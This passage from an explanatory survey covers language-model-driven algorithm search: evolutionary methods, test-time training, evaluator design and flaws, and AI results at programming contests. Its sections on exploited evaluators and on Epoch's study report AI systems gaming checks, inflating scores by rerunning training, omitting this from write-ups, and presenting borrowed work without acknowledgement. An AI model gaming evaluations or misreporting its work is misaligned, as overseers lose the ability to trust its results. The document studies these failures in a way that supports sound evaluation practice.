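| No | No | (0.2/0.8) · (0.9/0.5) | 0.45 |
| No | Yes | (0.2/0.8) · (0.1/0.5) | 0.05 |

A program that only repairs crossings is nine times as likely to become a parent as one that also shuffles, even if the two have the same score.

Leleu and colleagues compared this rule with choosing the best program, one of the best five, or any program at random. They ran each rule 60 times, for 25 rounds per run, on each of several mathematical problems, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. The concept-based rule achieved higher average scores, mainly because fewer of its runs ended badly. The search identified similar good concepts in successful and unsuccessful runs, but it collected much more information about bad concepts in the successful runs. This is a correlation between runs, so it doesn't prove that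 avoiding bad concepts caused the success.

The researchers also replaced the language model with a simulation in which every concept had a known value, and the method's estimates agreed closely with those values. But the simulation added the values together, which suits a method that scores concepts one by one. In real programs, a concept's value often depends on the other concepts used with it. A hash table doesn't help with Two Sum unless the program also looks for each number's partner. If the search had produced only programs that used hash tables badly, the method could give hash tables a low score and avoid them. To reduce this risk, the method occasionally prompts the model to try a rarely used concept.

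### Hypotheses before experiments

Counting concepts shows which ideas go with high scores, but not why. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tried to make a model work this out by following the scientific method. The task was to write an algorithm that finds the short DNA patterns to which particular proteins bind. In each round, an agent running the model GLM-4.7 had to follow these steps:

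1. Write down a hypothesis about why a change should help.
2. Predict the new score as a numerical range.
3. Change the code and run a quick test.
4. After the full evaluation, read the results for each protein and explain any difference from the prediction.

When progress stalled, a second agent started without the history of past experiments and received a randomly generated challenge to the problem's assumptions.

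The search produced DALE, an algorithm that scored 0.842 at telling real binding regions from shuffled DNA, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. STREME, a standard tool, scored 0.803 and took 11 times as long.

Smith contrasts the roughly 2,100 model calls in this search with the two million programs that FunSearch generated for one problem. The two figures are not comparable. FunSearch was looking for a large mathematical construction, while DALE had to beat a biology tool. Each FunSearch call produced one short function, but each of Smith's was a whole agent session averaging about 106,000 tokens. Smith puts the costs much closer together, at a few hundred dollars for the DNA search and $800 to $1,400 for FunSearch's.

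Smith then tested whether the scientific method had helped, following a plan registered in advance. Smith ran each version of the system ten times and compared the runs after each had evaluated 15 programs. The baseline was the expected best score from 15 independent attempts.

| Version | Score | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 0.794 | 111 million |
| Full procedure without predictions | 0.843 | not given |
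| No scientific-method steps | 0.846 | not given |
| Best of 15 independent attempts | 0.846 | about 15 million |
| Only the task, the test interface, a baseline and the last attempt | 0.890 | 6.9 million |

The full procedure did worse than independent attempts and used over seven times as many tokens. The agent's predictions were also poor. Only 32% to 61% of scores, depending on the version, fell within the predicted range. Most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic, and the predictions did not improve during a run.

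Replacing case-by-case results with a single overall score did no harm in the full procedure, but it lowered the score from 0.846 to 0.811 in the version without the scientific-method steps. Ten runs per version are too few to tell whether a difference of that size is real.

The minimal prompt's lead did not carry over to a separate test on 53 datasets, where the best program from the full procedure scored 0.877, the best independent attempt 0.876, and the best program from the minimal prompt 0.874.

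Smith concludes that agents recombine what the model learned in training and cannot reason beyond it. One model's results on one task cannot support such a general claim, and a stronger model might make more useful predictions. The results do show that a model can follow the form of the scientific method without getting better at the search. The procedure must also test hypotheses one at a time, because each depends on the previous result, whereas an evolutionary system can test many programs at once.

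### Training on the problem itself

A prompt has room for only a few earlier programs, but training can store lessons from thousands of attempts in the model's parameters. The model trains on the one problem it is trying to solve, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning prepares a model for many future problems.

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su et al., 2025) combines this training with an evolutionary store of up to 10,000 programs. In each step, the system picks 32 parent programs from the store, a small open-weight model writes 16 edits of each, and the scores of the 512 new programs become rewards for GRPO. Since most edits make a strong program worse, the model could earn a reliable reward by returning the best program unchanged. The system therefore penalises any program that duplicates one in the store.

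Wang and colleagues ran the same search with and without training on four mathematical problems, and training gave better average results on all of them. On circle packing, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 2.35 after 200 steps with training and 2.10 after 600 steps without it. (Each training step takes more computation, so the saving is smaller than these numbers suggest.)

Even with training, the model needed the store of programs. When every attempt started from the original program, the trained model did worse than an untrained one that could build on earlier results. A small model almost never writes an advanced program in a single step, so the trained model had few good attempts to learn from.

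Some of the learning carried over to other problems. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on circle packing and, without training it further, used it on mathematical problems it had not trained on. Its average results were better than the original model's.

### Rewarding the best result

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, also changed the goal of the training. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, but a search for a record needs only one outstanding program. Their method, TTT-Discover, maximises

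log E[e^(β · R)]

where R is the reward, E is the average over the model's answers, and β sets how much the best answers count. When β is close to zero, this is nearly the same as maximising the average. As β grows, the best answer matters more and more. An answer's advantage is e^(β · R), divided by the group's average of that quantity, minus 1. For four answers and β = 1, leaving out a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the advantages are:

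| Reward | Advantage when maximising the average | Advantage in TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.87 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.65 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.58 |

Maximising the average reinforces the answer with a reward of 3 because it is above average. TTT-Discover slightly discourages that answer and reinforces only the best one.

If β is too large early on, a few lucky answers dominate and training becomes unstable. If it is too small later, when rewards differ only slightly, the model learns almost nothing. TTT-Discover therefore recalculates β for each starting program, so that the weights stay about as concentrated as they would be if half the answers shared the weight equally and the rest got none.

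The search chooses starting programs by adapting the formula that AlphaGo Zero uses to choose moves. The formula's value term, Q, is now the best score among the programs written from a given starting point instead of their average score. The formula keeps its bonus for rarely tried options, which preserves some variety.

A run has 50 training steps. In each step, the model writes 64 answers for each of eight starting programs, or 25,600 answers over the whole run. A run with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b costs about $500 per problem. The table shows the results as of January 2026. In Erdős's minimum overlap problem, the goal is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no difference between members of the two groups occurs too often. TriMul is an operation used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

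| Problem | Better | Best human | Best earlier AI | 25,600 independent samples | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an H100 GPU, microseconds | Lower | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
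| AtCoder, fishing net | Higher | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder, production planning | Higher | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |

ThetaEvolve set the earlier record for the first autocorrelation inequality by slightly adjusting AlphaEvolve's solution. TTT-Discover started from random functions and found a different solution.

Some of the other records are less impressive than they look. Yuksekgonul and colleagues entered both AtCoder problems after the contests had ended. On the fishing-net problem, their search started from another AI system's program, which would have placed fifth, and their final program beat the human winner by about 0.01%. In a second GPU contest, TTT-Discover's code was no faster than the best human entry. The TriMul organisers judged that TTT-Discover's winning code used a strategy similar to the best human one but carried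 it out better, by merging more operations to reduce memory traffic.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran TriMul with parts of the method removed:

| Training | Reuses earlier programs | Best time, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the best result | Yes | 1,203 |
| Maximises the average | Yes | 1,986 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Favours the best result | No | 5,274 |
| None | No | 5,352 |

Reusing programs made the largest difference. Training gave a further large improvement, but only when its objective favoured the best result. The comparison covers a single task, so it is unclear how far this holds elsewhere.

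Training on one problem produces a specialised model, so each new problem needs its own run, even if some skills transfer. This method also can't be used with models whose developers don't let outsiders train them. TTT-Discover works only when scores can improve gradually, because, like GRPO, it learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail.

### Zarankiewicz numbers without training

Some new results need no training. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used OpenEvolve with models whose parameters stayed fixed, despite the word "reinforced" in the title. They wanted to fit as many ones as possible into a grid of zeros and ones without any three rows and three columns having ones in all nine cells where they cross. This maximum is called a Zarankiewicz number.

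Each program produced two grids. The first had to obey the rule, and its score was doubled if it matched the best result so far and quadrupled if it beat that result. The second could break the rule but earned more credit for fewer violations, so near misses could also guide the search.

The search found an 11 by 21 grid with 116 ones, an 11 by 22 grid with 121 and a 12 by 22 grid with 132. Other researchers had already proved that grids of these sizes could not hold more, so these are now known to be the maximums. Bhan and colleagues also gave lower bounds for 41 other sizes, for which they know of no earlier published bounds. When they tried seven sizes with known maximums, the search reached the maximum for only four, so some of the 41 bounds can probably be improved.

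The search cost about $15 to $30 per grid size, far less than a TTT-Discover run, but Bhan and colleagues did not test whether training would have found the grids their search missed. Of the seven programs that reached a known maximum or upper bound, two do little more than print a finished grid, so they are no help with any other size.

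## How candidate algorithms are judged, and how judging fails

A search for algorithms has to rely on an evaluator that someone wrote. Most evaluators only approximate what the researchers want, unlike the scoring rule in Go, which determines the winner of every game exactly. Because the search keeps whatever scores well, it will keep a program that is wrong, or that works only on the test data, if the evaluator gives it a high score. The more candidates the search tries, the more likely it is to find such a program.

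### What each kind of evaluator certifies

| Evaluator | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Correct output on the tested inputs | All other inputs |
| Timing | Speed on one machine and a few inputs | Growth rate, and the reason for the speed |
| Score on sample instances | Average quality on those instances | Other kinds of instance, and the best possible score |
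| Machine-checked proof | A formal statement, for every input it covers | Whether the statement says what people meant |

Random tests often miss rare errors. A program that fails on one input in a thousand still passes 1,000 random tests about 37% of the time, and one that fails on one input in a million almost always passes. Contest organisers therefore add inputs designed to break plausible but wrong programs.

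Running time doesn't show whether a program is correct, so the evaluator that Press and colleagues built for AlgoTune also validates each program's output. Running time also doesn't show whether a program is fast because of a better algorithm or because it calls a well-optimised library. Timings of GPU programs can be misleading too, because the main program sends work to the GPU and continues running before that work is done. A timer that doesn't wait for the GPU to finish measures only the time taken to send the work.

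A machine-checked proof rules out errors in the argument but not in the specification. Suppose someone formalises Two Sum and requires two positions whose numbers add up to the target, but forgets to require that the positions differ. The faulty hash-table program that pairs a 4 with itself to make 8 would satisfy this specification, and a proof checker would rightly accept a proof that it does.

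### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose a search produces 1,000 equally good programs, and the evaluator's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 1%. The search picks the program with the highest score, which is the one with the largest positive error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of 1,000 is on average 3.24 standard deviations above zero. The chosen program therefore looks about 3.2% better than it is, even though the search has found no improvement.

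| Equally good candidates | Average overstatement of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 3.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9% |

In practice, candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5%, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12%, and the winner scores about 3.6% above the average program. True differences account for a fifth of the variance in the scores, so on average only a fifth of that lead, about 0.7%, is real.

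Rescoring the winner on fresh test instances exposes the error, because its luck on the old instances doesn't carry over and its new score is right on average. But choosing a winner again on the fresh instances brings back some of the error. One compromise is to rescore only the ten leading programs, with 100 fresh runs each. Averaging 100 runs reduces the noise to 0.1%, and the best of the ten then looks only about 0.15% better than it is. This takes 1,000 extra runs, compared with 100,000 for rescoring every candidate as thoroughly.

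An evaluator that always gives the same program the same score has this problem too. If every route-finding program runs on the same 100 maps, some programs will happen to suit those maps. This may explain why ShinkaEvolve raised a program's public AtCoder score but lowered its rating on hidden inputs.

### Bin-packing rules on unfamiliar data

Testing a program on new instances from the same source doesn't show how it handles different data. FunSearch, the system that found the cap set of 512 points, also evolved rules for online bin packing. In this problem, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and the program must put each into a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. Best-Fit, a standard hand-designed rule, puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it. FunSearch's rules beat Best-Fit in the original tests.

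In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) objected that such tests used few instances, mostly from the same distribution as the training data. They compared five evolved rules with five hand-designed ones on 6,064 instances from 12 data sets. Three of the evolved rules came from FunSearch and two from a later system, Evolution of Heuristics.

Best-Fit came first overall. One FunSearch rule came second, but another came last on every data set. FunSearch had evolved the last-place rule on item sizes from a Weibull distribution, a family of curves that resembles many real workloads. The table shows how many bins that rule used beyond a lower bound, the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin.

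| Rule | Weibull, 1,000 items | Weibull, 10,000 items | 12 varied data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-Fit | 4.63% | 4.00% | 5.85% |
| FunSearch's Weibull rule | 3.66% | 0.37% | 113.21% |

FunSearch's bin-packing rule was excellent on the data it was evolved for, but it used more than twice the minimum number of bins on other data. It came last even on the collection's one Weibull data set, which had different parameters from the data it was evolved for.

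One possible reason is that the rule's choices, unlike Best-Fit's, may depend on the unit in which sizes are measured. Its formula adds terms such as the square of a bin's free space divided by the square of the item's size, and the same square divided by the cube of the item's size. Switching from centimetres to millimetres would change the balance between these terms without changing the packing problem.

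The FunSearch rule that came second scores each bin by the space that would be left over. It gives 3 points for a gap of three units, 0.9 for nine and 0.98 for twenty, so a tight fit or a large remainder scores higher than a small gap that later items are unlikely to fill. Its thresholds assume a particular scale, but when bins hold thousands of units, nearly all bins get the same score, so the rule does little harm.

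Sim and colleagues also tried to improve the five evolved rules by retuning their constants. They found no better constants for one rule, and for the other four, retuning changed the results across the whole collection by at most 2.5%. Retuning made the second-placed rule worse on all four standard data sets of the kind FunSearch had evolved it for, and on one of them the excess rose from 2.47% to 5.16%. Selection error is a likely cause, because the tuning program used 5,000 evaluations but only five instances.

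Even a large new test set can be too narrow. Sim and colleagues generated 900 more instances, with each of nine rules meant to win 100 of them. On these, the FunSearch rule that had ranked eighth on the 12 data sets generalised best, coming within 1% of the winner on 28% of the instances it had not won. The item sizes in all 900 instances came from a single distribution, which probably explains why the rule did better here than on the 12 data sets.

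A specialised rule can still be valuable to someone whose data stay the same. For example, Google's evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines only has to suit Google's workload. But its users need to notice when the workload changes, and the rule has to save enough to cover the cost of the search.

### Programs that exploited the evaluator

Some programs score well without solving even the test instances. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster GPU code. The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for some operations. Outside programmers soon found that one program with a reported speed-up of about 150 times was about three times slower than the standard code.

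The evaluator had computed the correct answer before running the candidate, and the candidate could apparently reuse memory that still held this answer. It therefore passed the correctness check without computing the answer itself. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited the evaluation code, and the company strengthened the checks. Running the candidate first or clearing the memory between the two computations closes this loophole.

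Mathematical evaluators can have similar loopholes. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited a checker that tested a condition at only finitely many points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it only at multiples of 1/1,000. The function cos(2000πx) would pass because it equals 1 at each of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

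A finer grid only makes the loophole smaller. Interval arithmetic can close it completely, because it computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds for a function over a whole range of inputs instead of its value at single points. For some problems, exact fractions can replace rounded decimals, so that rounding errors can't raise a program's score. Both methods slow the evaluator down, so a search can use a quick approximate check for most candidates and a rigorous one for those that score highest.

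### When a trial means training a model

A new way of training neural networks is much harder to judge. To score a candidate, the evaluator has to train a network with it, which can take hours, and the result varies with the random numbers used in training.

When trials are quick, researchers can reduce the noise in the results by averaging many runs. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, in which each solution was run 200 times. This makes the average about 14 times less noisy than a single run. Few researchers could afford 200 runs of a method for training large models.

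A training method should also work on more than the data used to develop it. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a benchmark that tests this. Each task gives a model a training program with one or more parts missing, such as the loss function, the formula that measures how wrong the network's answers are. The model writes the missing parts and experiments on known data sets, and an evaluator tests the finished method on hidden ones. To prevent cheating, the evaluator restores any other files the model changed and creates the code for the hidden test only after the search has ended.

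Goldie and colleagues tested three open-weight models from 2025, with three attempts per task. The best, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced a working method in 65.7% of attempts. Its success rate was 71.3% when one part was missing and 40.5% when all the replaceable parts were missing. Some programs failed on the hidden data because the model had written the dimensions of the known data into the code.

No model outperformed the standard components overall, although each could have matched their score by reproducing them. The researchers' Elo ratings imply that the standard components would beat DeepSeek's methods in about 64% of comparisons on the known data and 70% on the hidden data. The difference is modest but in the direction that overfitting would produce.

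A stronger model also revised DeepSeek's instructions 30 times to improve its results on hidden data. When the revisions used 30 different tasks, DeepSeek's rating on the hidden data was 1,067, compared with 978 for five tasks and 965 for one. On the known data, the instructions from five tasks rated slightly higher, at 1,063 against 1,047, so choosing by the known data alone would have selected instructions that did worse on the hidden data.

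### Can a model reinvent a recent training method?

In 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the more open task of inventing a method for further training a language model. It compared the results with SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation), a recent human invention that neither model had seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes the experiment, and Owen and Bye (2026) summarise it under the same title.

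SDPO addresses a weakness of methods such as GRPO, which learn only from each attempt's reward. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a failed program often also produces an error message that helps explain the failure. In SDPO, the model reprocesses its attempt with this feedback in the prompt. Training then moves its original token probabilities towards those it assigns with the feedback, so different tokens in the same attempt can receive different amounts of credit.

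Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. It had to come up with ideas, write the code, analyse the results and decide what to try next.

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No improvement on the existing method |
| Claude Fable 5, separate test | Had the paper | Did not match SDPO |
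| GPT-6 Astra | Probably from training | Highest score, but below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably from training | Did not match SDPO |

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method that followed the rules. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods available to Sol.

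Both models also inflated their scores through selection error, by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning better saved copies of the trained model. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking (raising a score without doing what it was supposed to measure), but they are unsure how far it was intentional, and a person had to check every result either way.

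GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra based its method on a partial reimplementation of SDPO without acknowledging it, and searched the starting code for the name SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. The change it presented as its main innovation contributed little to its score.

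The results come from one problem, and Epoch compared the models with SDPO, a published success, though many human projects don't produce a method as good. These limitations are a weaker explanation for the newer models' failure to match SDPO, because those models probably knew the method and did not have to invent it.

### Ideas, trial cost or judgment

A shortage of new ideas is part of the problem. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports an evolutionary search that tested its ideas by running them. In ten rounds, it found a post-training method that scored 69.4%, against 48.0% for GRPO, and cut the time to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. But the ideas usually stopped improving early. Reinforcement learning on the results improved the average idea but not the best one, because the models settled on simple ideas.

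Changes to how a network learns also seem to improve scores more than changes to settings. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) sorted 263 submissions by coding agents into two groups. Those that changed the learning method, for example through a new loss function, improved the score by an average of 0.226, compared with 0.126 for those that changed only settings such as the computing budget. Stronger agents may be more willing to change the learning method, so the figures don't prove that every agent should. The agents that spent the most did not rank highest.

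Good ideas are harder to recognise when each trial takes a lot of compute. Suppose that a new method is truly 1% better than the old one, and each training run has a random error of 1%. With one run of each, the new method will look worse about 24% of the time. Eight runs of each reduce this to about 2%. If one run takes 100 GPU-hours, those 16 runs use 1,600 hours for a single comparison, more than half of what each model had in Epoch's test. A researcher with limited compute therefore has to judge which ideas to test thoroughly.

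In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found this judgment lacking. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data have changed. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and GPUs for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

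Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to failing GPU systems. Its first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas, but it abandoned the most ambitious ones after tests on small or artificial data sets. In the project on personas, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both projects ended with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, so a larger budget alone would not have helped.

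The agent also had access to AI reviewers, and many of their criticisms matched those of the human experts. It responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments. When the reviewers disagreed, it gave too much weight to the most lenient one. The AI reviewers might be useful evaluators for training better research agents, but Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

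A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. Still, two research questions are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agent tended to withdraw attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

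The evidence suggests that judgment is the main bottleneck when no reliable score exists. When one does exist, much of the judgment goes into designing it. Anthropic had AI agents study how weaker models can supervise stronger ones. The agents made progress on a measurable score but also exploited it in ways Anthropic had not expected. Anthropic similarly concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research was moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

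Newer models still have this weakness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work in November, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In the research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. A search that used one of these models as its evaluator could therefore reject a better candidate in favour of the model's own.

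## Contest problems with exact solutions

Solutions to programming contest problems are easier to judge than research, because the setters already have a correct solution and the judge returns a clear verdict. The main remaining difficulty is finding the algorithm. In mid-2025, the best language models still failed on the hardest contest problems. A year later, an OpenAI system solved two problems that no finalist had solved at one of the most prestigious contests.

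### What the setter withholds and what the setter gives away

Setters write new problems for each major contest, so neither contestants nor a model whose training data end before the contest can look up the answers. The problem statement doesn't name a method, and the code is often short once a contestant has the idea. The Decoder reports that Psyho, the competitive programmer who beat OpenAI's model in a 2025 contest, told followers that AtCoder's onsite algorithm problems take an extreme amount of thinking but are relatively easy to implement. A contestant who fails to solve one has probably missed the idea.

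Contestants still know more than someone working on an open research problem, because they know that a fast enough solution exists and can roughly estimate its running time from the input limits. One problem in a Codeforces contest on 21 November 2026 takes a string of up to 100,000 letters, forms all its rotations, and reorders the letters of each rotation in the same way. The program must find the two resulting strings with the longest common prefix. There can be up to about five billion pairs, so contestants can immediately tell that comparing them all would be too slow.

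Known techniques are often enough for such problems. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site NetEase, reports that testers gave this problem to GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon. The problem was newer than the training data of all three models, and none had internet access. Each finished within about nine minutes, and all three arrived at the same solution. Gemini's program computes numbers called fingerprints from stretches of text, compares them, and checks the letters themselves when two fingerprints match. This is hashing again, applied to a new question. Fifty-eight people had also solved the problem by the end of the contest.

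### A game that one contestant in 519 could solve

The testers also used E2, a much harder problem from the same contest. Alice and Bob each have pieces of various sizes. On each turn, a player either passes or strikes one of the opponent's pieces with one of their own. The smaller piece leaves the game, and if the two are equal, both leave. A player who runs out of pieces loses. The game is a draw if both players run out together or if play never ends. The program has to work out the result when both sides play perfectly.

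A computer can solve small positions by exploring every line of play, but this soon becomes impossible as the number of pieces grows, so the contestant has to find a rule that gives the result without playing out the game.

GPT and Gemini both started by comparing the players' largest pieces. If Alice's largest piece is a 5 and Bob's is a 3, Bob can't remove the 5, but Alice can use it to remove one of his pieces every turn without losing it, so she wins however many 3s he has. If their largest pieces are the same size, the player with more of them wins. For example, if Alice has two 5s and Bob has one, she can trade one of hers for his and still have a 5 left.

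The difficult positions are those in which both the size and the number are equal. The result can then depend on the smaller pieces and on whose turn it is:

| Alice's pieces | Bob's pieces | To move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3, 3, 3 | Either | Alice wins |
| 5, 5 | 5, 4, 4 | Either | Alice wins |
| 5, 1 | 5 | Alice | Alice wins |
| 5, 1 | 5 | Bob | Draw |
| 5, 1 | 5, 2 | Alice | Draw |

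In the last position, Alice loses if she trades the 5s immediately, because her 1 then faces Bob's 2. She should first use her 5 to remove the 2. Bob must then use his 5 to remove her 1, or she would trade the 5s and have a piece left. This leaves each player with a single 5, and neither can win.

Both models' programs break tied positions down further and use a common data structure to make each step fast. The data structure comes from textbooks, but a contestant has to work out the rule from this game.

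Codeforces restricts this division to people rated at least 1,900. Of the 519 who took part, 11 submitted a program for E2 and one succeeded, almost 110 minutes into the two-hour contest. GPT returned its program after 12 minutes and 31 seconds, and Gemini after 15 minutes and 32 seconds.

The testers compared these programs with a brute-force solver on small positions, with at most four pieces per player and sizes from 1 to 5, and found no errors. They had no such solver for large positions, but the two programs agreed on six large inputs. These results are good evidence that the central rule is right. However, the testers did not submit the programs to the official judge, so both could share a mistake that appears only with more pieces, and one might exceed the official time limit.

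Claude had its tools switched off in its first run on E2, while Gemini could write and run programs and GPT could run commands. After seven and a half minutes and about 44,000 tokens, Claude returned a command that would have written a brute-force solver to test its conjecture. It could not run the command, so this attempt is weak evidence of whether it could have solved the problem.

### The hardest problems in 2025

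In June 2025, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues published LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of contest problems that olympiad medallists had helped to analyse. With one attempt per problem and no outside tools, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones, which have a Codeforces difficulty rating above 3,000. The models did well on problems that mainly required a lot of code and badly on those that required a subtle observation or a careful division into cases.

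That result is now out of date. In 2026 tests by Ficek and colleagues, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% of LiveCodeBench Pro with one answer per problem. This overall score doesn't by itself show progress on the hardest group. E2 is more direct evidence, because a problem that only one of 519 strong contestants solved would almost certainly belong to that group.

Contest results from 2025 had already suggested that the failure was temporary. At that year's IOI, the olympiad for school students, an OpenAI system scored higher than all but five of the 330 human contestants. A year earlier, OpenAI's entry had finished in the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal.

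The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) held its finals in September 2025. Teams of three students shared one computer and had five hours to solve 12 problems. The best team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to the standings at CPHOF, a site that archives contest results. OpenAI's entry, a group of general reasoning models, solved all 12. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last on its ninth submission.

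Ticong (2025) reports in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, including one that no human team had solved. The St. Petersburg team must therefore have solved all the others, so this was the only problem that no human team could solve in the time available. Google's system competed remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the students. Willison (2025) quotes Google's developers on these conditions and adds that OpenAI's models could run code but had no internet access.

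No newer ICPC finals exist for comparison. The University of Waterloo's *Waterloo takes second place at 2026 ICPC North America Championship* (2026) gives November 2026 as the date of the next finals, in Dubai, but the ICPC now lists them for April 2027.

### Seven hours at the AtCoder finals

The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring 12 of the world's best competitive programmers to Japan. The contest has an Algorithm Division, for problems with exact solutions, and a Heuristic Division, for score-based problems. In 2025, OpenAI's models were not good enough to enter the Algorithm Division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In July 2026, an OpenAI system entered it as an exhibition contestant, just after winning the Heuristic Division. OpenAI sponsored the event.

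The organisers had made the contest longer. The 2025 division lasted five hours, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm*. The 2026 one lasted seven, the length given in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)*, a version that anyone could enter. It had five problems, with the points set out in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*:

| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Human runner-up |
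|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved quickly | Solved |
| B | 900 | Solved quickly | Solved |
| C | 1,500 | Solved quickly | Not solved |
| D | 2,500 | Solved after about three hours | Solved |
| E | 2,500 | Solved later | Not solved |
| Total | 8,300 | 8,300 | 4,300 |

The runner-up, who competes as tour1st, must have solved A, B and D, since no human solved C or E and no other combination of the remaining problems adds up to 4,300.

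Psyho considered D and E unusually hard even for AtCoder. After two hours and several failed attempts, they were the only two problems that OpenAI's system, which had no internet access, had not solved. By then, no human had solved more than one problem. OpenAI's Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion, said on the livestream that D and E were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. He compared the underlying model to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, and said that six months earlier the team could not have solved most of these problems.

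The system lost no points for its failed attempts. AtCoder judges programs during the contest and adds five minutes to a contestant's penalty time for each wrong submission, but penalty time only breaks ties. A contestant learns from a rejection that the program is wrong, but not which idea to try next. Human finalists had the same feedback, but a system that can write many programs in parallel can make more use of it.

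The problems that are hard for people evidently differ from those that are hard for a model. C was about as easy for the system as A and B, but no finalist solved it in seven hours. D delayed the system for three hours, but at least one finalist solved it. However, the finalists also had to choose how to spend their time, and D was worth 1,000 points more than C, so some of them might have solved C if they had worked on nothing else.

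### The 2026 olympiad

A month later, nearly 400 school students competed in the 2026 IOI in Tashkent. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) reports that Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points out of 600. Nvidia's system scored 535.4 on the same problems, and the gold medal threshold was 361.12.

Ficek and colleagues ran the system during the contest, before the problems were public. They followed the students' rules, with two five-hour sessions, no internet access and at most one submission a minute. But the system was not an official contestant, and the olympiad did not supervise the run. It scored 64.6 points below full marks, so it did not completely solve every problem.

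The live run was a single attempt. Ficek and colleagues later ran their standard procedure five times on the same problems. The average score was 521.72, well above Xu's, but the lowest was 495.0, which would have placed just behind him.

### Computation and human time limits

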